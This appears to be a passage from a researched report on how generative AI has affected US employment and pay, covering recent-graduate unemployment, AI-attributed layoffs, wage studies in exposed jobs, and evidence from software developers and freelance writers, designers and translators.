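Young graduates are doing worse than graduates in general. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, and *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports that 5.2% of them were unemployed in the third quarter of 2026. That was the lowest rate in more than a year, but still above 3.6%, the rate in March 2019. Of those with jobs, 42.5% were underemployed, meaning they worked in occupations that don't usually require a degree.

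Recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than the average worker. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, dates the reversal to early 2019 and finds that by mid-2026 the gap was the widest on record. Something other than generative AI must have caused the reversal, since it happened before the technology was widely used, but AI may have widened the gap since then.

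The class of 2026 was the first to graduate after AI agents came into wide use, and some business leaders expected it to struggle. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that the class's unemployment rate could be the highest in years even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* using the CPS, the survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate.

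Fairlie and Wu looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree but no higher degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because a new class enters the job market all at once. They therefore compared the summer of 2026 with the summers of the previous four years. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, to distinguish a problem specific to new graduates from a weak job market for all graduates or all young people.

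Unemployment among recent graduates followed its usual pattern in the summer of 2026, rising in June and then starting to fall. It did not rise significantly relative to either of the other groups.

Official unemployment figures count only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks, so they leave out graduates who have given up searching. Fairlie and Wu also calculated a wider rate that includes people who say they want a job but aren't looking. This rate is nearly two percentage points higher for recent graduates, but it did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

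Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where more of the work can be done remotely. That fits Lambert and Schindler's argument that remote work makes firms reluctant to take on beginners. Fairlie and Wu call their analysis descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI.

### How large an effect could the survey miss?

"No significant rise" can mean that nothing happened or that the sample was too small to detect it. The margin of error for the rate among all graduates aged 25 and over gives a rough idea of which applies here. Margins grow as the group gets smaller and as its unemployment rate gets closer to 50%. Suppose there are a fifteenth as many recent graduates in the labour force, and that 7.5% of them are unemployed in summer, compared with 2.9% of the larger group. The margin for a change in their rate between two single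 months is then

0.35 × √(15 × (0.075 × 0.925) / (0.029 × 0.971)) ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

Averaging three summer months would cut this to about 1.2 points if each month had a new sample, but the CPS interviews the same households for several months in a row, so the reduction is smaller. Using four earlier summers as the baseline reduces noise, while subtracting the change in another group adds it. The study could therefore easily miss a rise of one point and might miss one of nearly two, but it would probably have detected a rise of three.

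A one-point rise is about what we would expect from the hiring evidence. If everyone missing from exposed jobs in Atkinson and Yamco's data had become unemployed, the unemployment rate for people aged 20 to 24 would have risen by about 0.9 points. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore consistent with the decline in junior hiring, but it is evidence against the idea that AI suddenly shut a large part of the class of 2026 out of work.

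There are other ways in which fewer professional openings could leave the unemployment rate unchanged:

- Graduates who take jobs in shops or restaurants count as employed.
- Graduates who stay on for a master's degree because they can't find work drop out of Fairlie and Wu's sample.
- If AI has been raising unemployment gradually since 2023, some of its effect is already in the earlier summers that serve as the baseline.

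Fairlie and Wu chose recent summers because the pandemic makes it hard to find a normal year to compare with. A 2019 starting point would come before the widespread use of generative AI, but the comparison would then include the lockdowns and their aftermath.

### Workers in exposed occupations

Massenkoff and McCrory's March 2026 study used the CPS to compare workers of all ages, contrasting the quarter with the highest observed exposure to AI with those who had none. Since late 2022, unemployment had risen very slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Anthropic, which published the study on its website, sells AI to employers and so has a commercial interest in the subject, though its chief executive has also been among the most outspoken in warning of job losses.

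This comparison is more precise than Fairlie and Wu's because it covers many more people. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they would have detected a difference of about one percentage point. A doubling of unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%, like the doubling of the national rate in the recession of 2007 to 2009, would have been obvious. But a rise confined to young workers would be harder to detect, because they are a small part of every exposed occupation. Massenkoff and McCrory found signs that people aged 22 to 25 were starting fewer jobs in those occupations, in line with the payroll data.

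Unemployment insurance records are less reassuring. Fairlie and Wu list a study of California claims by Hyman and colleagues (2026) among the research that found worse outcomes in AI-exposed occupations. California is not typical, however. It has about 12% of the US population but a fifth of the job cuts that employers announced in 2026, and it is home to many of the technology companies that over-hired during the pandemic. Frank and colleagues showed that claims in exposed occupations nationally began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

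### The 1.5 million missing jobs

A much larger estimate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if earlier trends had continued (summarised in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). They extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, and subtracted the actual 31.9 million.

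White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, from about 32.6 million, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are the difference between the April 2023 level and the trend line. These jobs were never created, so whether to count them as missing depends on which trend line is used.

The line is extended as if white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old pace for seven years after 2019. Actual employment is 4.5% below the line, but if annual growth without AI would have been 0.7 percentage points lower than that pace, that would account for the whole shortfall. A slowdown of that size is plausible when the labour force is shrinking. The line also may not describe normal growth, because the years it is based on include a deep recession and a slow recovery, and 2019 came at the end of a long expansion.

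Measuring from April 2023 also makes a decline easier to show, because that month came soon after the pandemic hiring boom. The researchers say the end of that boom and higher interest rates may explain part of the gap.

Still, white-collar jobs fell by 700,000, or about 2%, over three and a half years of growth elsewhere. The researchers attribute the fall to firms not hiring rather than to layoffs, which agrees with the payroll data. Most of it probably happened before the past year, since employment in the three office-based industries has been flat since November 2025, though the report may define white-collar work differently.

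### Layoffs attributed to AI

The best-known count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by stated reason. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the total for November 2026 at 75,321. Employers cited AI for 20,992 of them, or 28%, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese financial news report on the same data. They cited market and economic conditions for a larger share, 33%.

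| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Cuts attributed to AI | about 55,000 | 142,393 |
| AI's share | 5% | 21% |

AI's share of job cuts has quadrupled, partly because other cuts have fallen so much. More than half of the drop in total cuts came from the government, which had made very large cuts in 2025.

These numbers are small compared with normal job turnover. In October 2025, 2.9 million Americans quit their jobs, according to official data reported by Robert Half, a staffing firm. November's AI cuts equal 0.7% of that number, and a smaller share of all separations, which also include dismissals and retirements. If everyone affected by the AI cuts of 2026 had become and stayed unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be less than 0.1 percentage points higher. The effect could be much larger in a profession where the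 cuts are concentrated, such as software development. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts for all reasons in the first 11 months of 2026, 16% more than a year earlier.

The monthly figures also vary widely. November's AI total of 20,992 cuts was more than 16 times October's, and one company may be responsible for most of the increase. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, up from 2,304 in November 2025, and Ohio's total rose from 1,380 to 15,790. Procter & Gamble, an Ohio-based consumer products company, said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. If that plan explains both increases and Challenger counted it under AI, it accounts for about 14,000 of the AI cuts. Without them, AI's share of the month's cuts would be about 11%.

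Most of those jobs would be in making and moving goods, not in the professions, and much of the automation may have nothing to do with language models. The cuts are also spread over four years, so a 20% to 30% reduction means the workforce shrinks by 5% to 9% a year. If at least that many people leave by choice each year, the company can make the cuts without dismissing anyone.

Insurance is more relevant to professionals. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate is among those planning to reduce staff through AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the count, said the companies citing AI for cuts now include insurers and consumer goods makers as well as technology firms (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

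### Are companies blaming AI for ordinary cuts?

A company that has overhired or has weak sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who calls AI a convenient scapegoat and says that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs companies were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has reasons to play down job losses.

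Layoffs at Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, show why it is hard to tell whether AI is responsible for the job cuts that companies attribute to it. In February 2026, Block cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI tools had changed how many people a company needs. But Block's workforce had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2022, so the company may have had thousands of jobs to cut without AI, even if Dorsey is right about the tools.

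A company's later actions are better evidence of whether AI has replaced workers than its announcements. Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice system was handling calls. The staff union objected that call volumes were rising, and in August the bank admitted its mistake and reversed the decision.

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in 2023 that AI could replace about 30% of some 26,000 back-office jobs within five years. Two years later he said that AI had taken over the work of a few hundred human resources staff. That is far fewer jobs than he had suggested, though the five years are not over. He also said that IBM's total employment had risen because it had hired more programmers and salespeople.

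The Challenger data fit the scapegoat theory but can't confirm it. If employers had just relabelled cuts they would have made anyway, cuts attributed to AI would rise without increasing the total, which in fact fell. But the total could equally have fallen because employers needed fewer cuts for ordinary economic reasons, even as AI caused more.

The count can also be too low. An employer worried about bad publicity may replace people with AI and call it restructuring. A firm that stops recruiting trainees has no layoffs to announce, so the count leaves out the change for which there is most evidence.

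### The forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Eighteen months later, unemployment is 4.0%. Neither change had happened by May 2026, the early end of his range, and the late end is May 2030.

For unemployment to reach even 10% by then, the number of unemployed Americans would have to rise from about 6.8 million to 17 million, or by 240,000 a month for three and a half years. That is equivalent to losing a third of the white-collar jobs in the Burning Glass count, with nobody who held them finding other work or leaving the labour force. White-collar employment has fallen by an average of less than 20,000 a month since April 2023.

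Losing half of the entry-level jobs would not be enough to produce such a rate. About 15.5% of people aged 20 to 24 work in the most exposed third of occupations, on Atkinson and Yamco's figures, and the age group makes up 9% of the labour force. If half of them lost their jobs and stayed unemployed, national unemployment would rise by

0.5 × 15.5% × 9% ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

Some people in entry-level jobs are older than 24, so the true figure would be higher, but still far below six points. Unemployment would reach Amodei's figure only if AI displaced large numbers of experienced workers, and there is hardly any evidence of that so far. His warning about entry-level jobs is closer to what has happened, although the 19% shortfall in the ADP data is well below 50% and AI may not have caused all of it.

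Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now. But Amodei's forecast assumed that AI would keep improving, and companies that have only just begun to use agents may take years to reorganise around them. Unemployment could also reach 10% for other reasons, as it did after the 2008 financial crisis, so a high national rate would support the forecast only if unemployment rose most in the occupations where employers were using AI to do the work.

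## What has happened to professional pay?

Pay in AI-exposed jobs has probably grown slightly more slowly than other pay since 2022. American payroll and government records mostly show small differences. But one study, which relies partly on modelled salaries, finds that starting pay in highly exposed jobs fell by about a tenth relative to jobs with little exposure. A few studies find gains. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study counts as pay.

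### Why AI could move pay either way

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect of automation on pay depends on which tasks it removes. In their model, everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do earn more. If the machine takes over the hard tasks, more people can do the job, so employment grows and pay falls.

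Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Pay is per hour, after inflation.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks, pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, jobs | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Accounting clerks stopped doing basic bookkeeping and were left with the problems that take training to solve. Inventory clerks still counted, weighed and shelved stock, but no longer did harder tasks such as calculating prices and checking stock against specifications. Growing demand for people to handle stock may explain some of the new inventory jobs, but that demand alone should have raised pay.

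Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations. They measured the expertise a task requires by how rare and specialised the words in its description are, then compared the tasks listed for each occupation in 1977 and 2018. In occupations that lost easy tasks, pay tended to rise and employment to fall, while in those that lost hard tasks, pay tended to fall and employment to rise. Separately, occupations that lost tasks overall also lost jobs. They acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in accounting jobs, which is that firms may have needed fewer clerks once each could do more.

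This theory is hard to apply to AI because the same task can be easy in one profession and hard in another. Summarising case law may be easy for an experienced lawyer but the hardest part of a paralegal's week. If AI does it, the theory predicts higher pay for the lawyer and lower pay for the paralegal. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe AI's effect on pay as a race between higher productivity, which raises pay, and easier entry into the occupation, which lowers it.

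### Payroll and government records

The ADP payroll data show little effect on pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that inflation-adjusted base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations at every age. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the gap in young people's employment and was not limited to young workers. Starting pay showed no obvious link with exposure for young new hires and rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older ones.

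Neither of Autor and Thompson's patterns fits these results well. If AI had removed mainly easy tasks, pay should have risen as junior employment fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may have removed both easy and hard tasks, with opposite effects on pay that roughly cancelled out.

Government records also point to a small effect. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker found that earnings of workers aged 22 to 24 grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries than in others. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the same Census Bureau data to compare the pay gap between exposed and other industries for new hires aged 22 to 24 with the gap for those aged 35 to 44. By this comparison, the younger group's pay fell by about 2.7%, but the standard error was 1.7 points, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a 6% fall to a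 slight rise. The measure covers only hires who stayed for at least a full calendar quarter.

### A larger fall in starting pay

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (December 2025) reported a much bigger effect in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*. They used Revelio Labs' data to compare American firms whose staff worked in more exposed occupations with the least exposed fifth of firms. After ChatGPT's release, starting pay at the more exposed firms fell by 4.5% relative to the least exposed fifth. It fell by 6.3% for junior positions, while senior pay held steady or rose.

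Azar and colleagues (2026) have since redesigned the study, now called *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*. It covers only industries that rely on office work, such as finance, information and professional services. In the Revelio data, it compares jobs within the same firm, and it controls for how suitable each occupation is for remote work. The table shows the pay gap between a job at the 90th percentile of AI exposure and one at the 10th, relative to the same gap in 2022.

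| Measure | Latest year | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, official employer survey | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay offered in job advertisements | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Estimated starting pay, all positions | 2026 | −10.8% |
| Estimated starting pay, junior | 2026 | −7.5% |
| Estimated starting pay, mid-level | 2026 | −3.2% |
| Estimated starting pay, senior | 2026 | −1.8% (not significant) |

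These changes are relative to pay in less exposed jobs. If real pay in the less exposed job rose by 3%, a relative fall of 4.9% would mean pay in the exposed job fell by about 2%.

Pay in junior jobs fell for workers of all ages, and the estimated fall was largest for those over 40. In the ADP data, by contrast, the decline in employment is concentrated among young workers. A 45-year-old in a junior office job may therefore have stayed employed but lost some bargaining power.

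The official survey is the most reliable of these sources because employers report what they pay. But the size of its result depends heavily on how the researchers weight the data. They gave some jobs more weight to make the more and less exposed groups more comparable, and found that pay in the more exposed group fell by 4.6% relative to the less exposed group, averaged over 2023 to 2025. The estimate implies a fall of only about 1.3% without the extra weights, and nearly 7% with a different weighting method.

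The estimated fall in starting pay is larger for all positions together than at any one level of seniority. One possible explanation is that exposed occupations now fill more of their new positions at lower levels, but most hiring studies find the opposite. The estimates also use different weights for each level, which may account for some of the difference.

### Fewer chances to move

AI could hold down pay even if nobody loses a job. The Axios article *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) suggests that executives' constant talk of replacing people may scare workers out of asking for raises or changing jobs. By July 2026, American wages were growing no faster than prices, and workers were quitting at about the same rate as in the mid-2010s.

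Azar and colleagues found that people in jobs more exposed to AI have become less likely to leave. The share moving straight to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to the 10th, a drop of more than a quarter from its earlier level. The share leaving for long spells without work did not change significantly. Changing employers is a common way to get a raise, and an employer that expects staff to stay has less reason to offer one.

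To see how much this might matter, Azar and colleagues estimated how strongly departures respond to pay. If 1% higher pay reduces departures by *e* per cent, a standard model of employers' bargaining power implies that

pay = value of the worker's output / (1 + 1/(2*e*)).

In the most exposed fifth of jobs, *e* fell from 5.2 to 2.9 after ChatGPT's release. Under the formula, this would reduce the pay of a worker who produces $100 an hour from about $91 to $85. The researchers stress that this is an illustration, since real employers do not set pay this way.

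The calculation doesn't explain why pay fell more in exposed jobs. In the least exposed fifth, the estimates imply that pay per $100 of output fell from about $79 to $73, a slightly larger percentage drop than in exposed jobs. Workers' bargaining power seems to have weakened across office work, so something else must account for the difference between occupations.

### Studies that found gains

A frequently mentioned finding that greater exposure to AI goes with higher pay has not held up. It comes from an earlier version of a survey study by Hartley and co-authors, which Frank and colleagues still cite for small positive wage effects. *Survey evidence on the labour market impacts of generative AI* (2025), a post on an economics blog, pointed out that the coefficients in that version's tables were negative, which would mean lower pay. The July 2026 version, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative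 Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), examines job advertisements and layoffs and no longer reports a wage result.

Other studies find gains or no effect. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in more exposed American occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment. In Finland, Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen found that pay in highly exposed jobs grew by about €78 a month more than in other jobs, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2025). In Denmark, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* found no detectable effect on earnings.

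A study described in ProMarket, an economics publication, found that output, employment and wages all grew in American sectors more exposed to AI between 2017 and 2024. Workers received only about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output linked to AI. But these gains began well before ChatGPT's release, so they may reflect older kinds of AI or the general growth of technology and finance.

### Graduates' first salaries

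Frank and colleagues studied the first jobs of about 1.3 million American graduates. Before ChatGPT's release, graduates who entered occupations more exposed to AI earned more than similar graduates in other occupations. Afterwards, that premium was about 70% smaller.

They also found that coursework covering tasks AI can do, such as writing and coding, reduced this loss slightly. For a graduate with one standard deviation more of this coursework than average, the premium fell by 0.051 standard deviations of log salary instead of 0.062, so the coursework offset less than a fifth of the loss.

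In highly exposed occupations, the slight first-job pay disadvantage associated with this coursework nearly disappeared after ChatGPT. Among graduates entering an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average, those with one standard deviation more of this coursework earned 0.020 standard deviations less than the others before ChatGPT and 0.005 less afterwards. The paper's abstract describes this change as "higher first-job pay", although these graduates still earned slightly less. As with their shorter job searches, self-selection may explain even this change.

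### Why the results differ

**Base pay is only part of what professionals earn.** The ADP figures leave out bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which are largest in many of the most exposed jobs. If a programmer earns a salary of $150,000 and receives $50,000 in shares, halving the shares cuts total pay by 12.5%, but the ADP data would not show the cut because base pay stays the same.

**Advertised pay can differ from what workers earn.** The person hired may negotiate a higher salary, and some advertised jobs are never filled. The mix of advertisements that include pay has also changed. New York City began requiring pay ranges in job advertisements in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and California followed in January 2023. Azar and colleagues control for changes that affect a whole metropolitan area, but the new rules could still have affected advertised pay differently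 in different occupations.

**Some salaries are estimates.** Revelio predicts what most people in its data earn from details such as job title, employer, location and seniority, using job advertisements, visa applications and salaries that people report online. Azar and colleagues' starting-pay results and Frank and colleagues' graduate salaries both rely on these predictions. If two graduates have the same title at the same firm and one negotiates an extra $5,000, Revelio's model will probably assign them the same salary. Azar and colleagues also found that advertised pay fell, so their result does not depend entirely on the model.

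**Average pay changes when the mix of staff changes.** Take a team of ten juniors and ten seniors. The firm hires fewer juniors and pays them less, but the seniors' pay stays the same:

| | Before | After | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 10 at $60,000 | 6 at $57,000 | −5% |
| Seniors | 10 at $120,000 | 10 at $120,000 | 0% |
| **Average pay** | **$90,000** | **$96,375** | **+7%** |

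Average pay rises by 7% even though nobody got a raise and juniors took a cut. A similar effect may explain why young software developers' pay grew faster than older developers' for a while in the ADP data. If firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, average pay among the remaining young developers would rise.

The effect on average pay across all ages should be much smaller, because young workers hold only about 7% of the jobs in the ADP data. If they earn 60% as much as everyone else and their number falls by 19%, average pay rises by about 0.5%, which is still enough to hide part of a small decline. Following the same people over time avoids this problem, so the slower pay growth among people who stayed in exposed jobs is more informative than the flat averages. But this method misses the raises that people would have received by moving to another firm.

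### Could pay simply be slow to adjust?

Employers rarely cut the pay of current employees, because doing so damages morale and drives good staff away. Economists call this wage stickiness. If AI makes a junior analyst's work worth 10% less to a firm, the firm may hire fewer analysts and leave salaries alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this is one reason employment has changed more than pay.

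Sticky pay would also help explain why Azar and colleagues found that starting pay fell more than pay across all workers. A firm can offer the next recruit less without cutting anyone's salary. In the ADP data, however, pay in exposed jobs grew more slowly for existing staff but not for young recruits, perhaps because employers are reluctant to pay new hires less than colleagues who do the same work.

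The explanation also becomes weaker with time. If prices rise by 3% a year, a firm that freezes salaries for three years cuts their real value by more than 8% without reducing anyone's pay in dollars. Employers had more than three years to do this by mid-2026, but the small differences in the ADP data suggest that most had not, at least in base pay.

### Do AI skills raise pay?

Azar and colleagues found that new hires who list generative AI skills on their professional profiles have starting pay 8% to 9% higher than others in the same occupation, firm and city. They do not treat this premium as an effect of the skills, and it does not show that learning to use AI raises a person's pay by that much. People who list these skills may also be more ambitious or better at their jobs, and well-paid work may give people more opportunity to learn them. Danish chatbot users, for example, were already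 better paid before ChatGPT existed.

The 8% to 9% figure also relies on salaries that Revelio's model estimates largely from the job, so much of the premium probably reflects people with AI skills holding more senior positions or better-paid job titles within the same occupation. It is weak evidence on whether an employer would pay someone more for knowing how to use AI in the same job.

Any premium for AI skills may also shrink as those skills become common. Azar and colleagues found that starting pay was about 1.5% lower where the share of workers listing AI skills was 10 percentage points higher, though this estimate doesn't adjust for AI exposure. An accountant who is the only one in the office able to set up an agent may be able to ask for more money, but not once the other accountants can do it too.

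## How do the effects differ between professions?

Of the professionals studied so far, freelance writers and translators show the clearest losses to AI. Job advertisements for software developers fell sharply, then partly recovered from early 2025, mainly for experienced developers. There is little evidence of large changes for lawyers and accountants, and radiologists have done well despite a famous prediction that AI would replace them. Part of the difference comes from how clients buy the work and who is liable for mistakes, but no simple rule fits every profession.

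### Software developers

In the first version of the ADP payroll study, published in August 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was almost 20% below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had kept growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since changed how they match job titles to occupations, so the 20% figure is now only a rough guide.

Job advertisements provide more recent data. The jobs website Indeed publishes an index of US advertisements for software developers, set to 100 in February 2020. These advertisements more than doubled during the boom of 2022, and only banking came close to that, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). By 7 February 2025 the index was down to 66 (FRED, *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*), although advertisements for all jobs were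 about 10% above their 2020 level.

Demand for developers has since picked up. Indeed Hiring Lab found that developer job advertisements rose by almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, and June 2026, while advertisements for all jobs fell by 7%. The starting date makes the recovery look stronger because developer advertisements were still falling that February. According to FRED, the index of developer advertisements was 72 on 1 May 2026, just 9% above its level on 7 February 2025. It was 28% below its pre-pandemic level and well under half of its 2022 peak.

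Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in advertisements between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, with some jobs in both groups. Fortune (2026) reports that developer advertisements grew 14% in the year to April. On these figures, senior roles contributed about ten of the 14 percentage points and all other roles about four. Advertisements below senior level therefore rose too, but many are for mid-level jobs that a new graduate could not get.

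AI wrote a growing share of code during these months, so the recovery is evidence against the idea that firms will need fewer programmers. Cheaper software may have led firms to order more of it, as happens when demand is elastic. But a boom in AI investment could also explain the recovery, because firms need engineers to build AI products whether or not code has become cheaper. More than 47% of developer advertisements now mention AI. Developer jobs have also risen as a share of all advertisements in most of the large economies that Indeed studied, but not in Germany or France. Firms there can buy the same coding agents, so local demand must also matter.

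### The early freelance studies

Freelance platforms such as Upwork provided some of the first evidence that AI was taking work from people. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected fields.

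After ChatGPT's release, freelance writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their earnings by 5.2% relative to other freelancers. Designers and illustrators had seen almost the same declines after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out earlier in 2022. The average freelancer in the study earned about $200 a month on the platform, so a 5.2% loss is roughly $10 a month.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) measured client demand rather than freelancers' earnings, using 1.2 million job posts on a large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Their comparison group was data entry, audio and video work, which they expected generative AI to affect least.

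| Kind of work | AI release studied | Change in job posts relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | ChatGPT | −30% |
| Software, app and web development | ChatGPT | −21% |
| Engineering | ChatGPT | −10% |
| Graphic design | Image generators | −18% |
| 3D modelling | Image generators | −16% |

A 30% fall in writing posts and a 2% fall in writers' jobs can both be right. Clients on the second platform hired someone for as few as a quarter of their posts, so many of the missing posts would never have led to a job. Hui and colleagues also could not see freelancers who had closed their accounts by April 2023, and those people may have lost the most work.

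The result for writers is more reliable than the one for designers. In the summary figures from the February 2024 draft by Demirci and colleagues, writing posts fell from 81 before ChatGPT to 58 afterwards for every 100 posts in the comparison group, a drop of more than a quarter. Graphic design posts fell only from 182 to 180 per 100. The 18% estimate for designers is probably so much larger because the researchers analysed weekly counts for each country, which can give a country with a handful of posts as much influence as one with thousands.

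### Later evidence from freelancers

Freelance writing has continued to shrink. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares Upwork job posts from the first half of 2026 with those from a year earlier. The last column of the table shows the change in each category's share of posts relative to its share a year earlier.

| Category | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Change in points | Proportional change |
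|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.27% | −0.57 | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.41% | −0.10 | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 | −11% |
| Accounting and bookkeeping | 3.80% | −0.16 | −4% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 | −1% |
| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 | +16% |
| Mobile development | 7.81% | +2.27 | +41% |

These are shares of all posts, so a category's share can rise even if its number of posts falls. The total number of posts fell from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, and content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast.

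Within programming, web development lost two percentage points of share, and mobile development gained about as much. Someone who builds simple websites may therefore have lost most of their clients, even though clients still want programmers.

Chin and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Upwork, also checked whether the activities for which people use ChatGPT most had lost share among freelancers. They called an activity AI-intensive if its share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 exceeded its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. They expected AI-intensive categories to lose share and the others to gain it, and 43 of the 63 categories did so. The exceptions were six AI-intensive categories that gained share and 14 other categories that lost it.

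Some of the lost freelance work has probably moved to clients' own staff. An earlier OpenAI report, cited by Chin and colleagues, found that 43.5% of work messages tied to a particular occupation concerned an occupation other than the user's own. For example, a marketing manager who used to buy blog posts from a freelancer may now write them with ChatGPT, so the freelancer loses income even though the posts still take someone's time.

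For designers, the evidence is mixed. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, found that 10 of the 11 in design and media used AI and seven said it was replacing work. One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most. Yet graphic design has kept nearly all of its share on Upwork. Clients may still pay designers to adapt a logo to a website, a shopfront and packaging, or the people who wanted only a cheap logo may never have been a large part of the market.

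Translators faced machine translation long before ChatGPT. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) reports that translator employment in the United States fell in areas where more people used the Google Translate app. ChatGPT seems to have made things worse for translators. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Qiao and co-authors that compared freelance translators with web developers between May 2022 and October 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the translators completed fewer tasks and earned less on average. The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* also reports falling demand for translation, copywriting and simple programming, based on more than three million freelance jobs.

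### Experience is worth less on the platforms

In the payroll data, young people in occupations exposed to AI have lost ground, while experienced workers mostly have not. On freelance platforms, by contrast, Hui and colleagues found that a strong track record did not protect freelancers, and that the best freelancers may have been hurt the most.

Siddiq and Zhang extended this to March 2026 in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026), using records of 2.26 million Upwork contracts. They trained a model that used the profiles, credentials, reputations and hourly rates of 49,610 freelancers to predict how much work each would get, and measured how much each kind of information contributed to the predictions. After ChatGPT's release, relative to unexposed categories, skills and reputation became about 8% less important in the most exposed categories, and price became about 1% more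 important. Both changes were largest towards the end of the period.

The price result is the weaker of the two because Siddiq and Zhang had each freelancer's rate only from March 2026 and assumed it had been roughly stable. A freelancer who lost clients and then cut their rate would appear in the data to have always charged the lower rate.

Generative AI may affect freelancers and employees differently because clients buy finished work, while employers hire people they have to supervise. A client who wants a product description can compare two drafts and choose the cheaper one, regardless of whether the writer relied on ten years' experience or a good chatbot. An employer choosing between a junior and a senior worker still wants the senior to check the result if AI does the junior's tasks.

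### Why work bought by the piece changes first

Ramp's *AI's first substitution* points out that a client can stop buying freelance work without severance pay or a personnel process, by letting the contract expire and not posting another. Freelance tasks also tend to be well defined and to require little knowledge of the client's business, which makes them easier to give to AI.

Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, by Hui and his co-authors, notes that even an employee hired mainly to write also answers emails, attends meetings and deals with clients. Suppose AI can produce 40% of the articles a company needs. If the company buys ten articles a month from freelancers, it can buy six next month. If it employs one writer, it still needs that person for the remaining articles and other tasks, so it is more likely to give the writer other work than to dismiss them, though it may not replace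 them when they leave.

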